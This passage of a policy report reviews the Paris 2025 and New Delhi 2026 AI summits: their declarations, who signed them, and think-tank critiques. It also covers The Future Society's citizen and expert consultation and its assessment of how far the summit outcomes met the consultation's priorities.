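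CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025. The size made agreement harder but suited France's wish to attract investment, and France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the UK, which had started the summit series, refused to sign. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports a British spokesperson's explanation that the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

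*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Bletchley as unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence. In Paris, that possibility had to compete for attention with investment, jobs and the environment. Participants at Bletchley had put off stronger safety measures until the French summit, but that summit produced no commitments to them.

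India's AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026, was larger again, with 600,000 recorded participants according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. The Indian government wanted to turn the discussion towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) counts 89 countries and organisations behind the closing declaration and calls its wording broad and generic, a concession needed to get so many to agree. The United States endorsed the declaration this time. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global institutions for AI.

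Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) expected little progress on international governance from New Delhi and thought smaller and regional meetings had better prospects. The AI Now Institute (2026) objected more fundamentally that governments can create an "illusion of progress" by endorsing voluntary schemes while companies carry on as before. The vague frameworks that followed Seoul are good evidence for this. But the scientific report and the institutes' tests suggest the objection doesn't apply to everything the summits produced, since both gave governments information they would otherwise have lacked.

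### How The Future Society judged the later summits

TFS helped prepare the Paris summit. It worked with the French Digital Council, the civic platform Make.org and two French academic institutes to run an official consultation of more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, and it led the expert part. According to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, the experts came from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. An interim report had collected the views of 84 of them.

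The consultation produced five priorities for the summit:

- global AI governance with a real role for civil society and poorer countries, including scientific cooperation on AI risks
- shared safety standards, with clear thresholds for oversight and a public report card on companies' commitments
- education about AI, and a task force on disruption to jobs
- environmental standards, including a ranking of models by efficiency
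- AI for public purposes such as healthcare, climate action and fighting disinformation

Participants favoured AI only where its value was clear and people could manage the risks, an attitude The Future Society (TFS) called "constructive vigilance". After the Paris summit, TFS used these priorities to assess the results in *Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?* This method is fairer than judging a summit by its host's announcements, although TFS had helped to draw up the priorities.

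The main outcomes techUK lists match some of the priorities better than others. Current AI, a new $400 million investment in AI for the public interest, fits the last priority, and a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact fits the fourth. The first full edition of Bengio's report partly meets the call for scientific cooperation, but governments had already commissioned it at Bletchley. The list includes no report card on companies, which would have been the most direct way to check the promises they made in Seoul.

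TFS also took part in the New Delhi summit and its side events, and published *Key Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. India had presented middle powers as a third force in AI, and TFS works mainly with these governments on rules for powerful systems. The Paris and New Delhi summits had different hosts and aims from Bletchley, so TFS's assessments of them can't be taken as verdicts on Bletchley.
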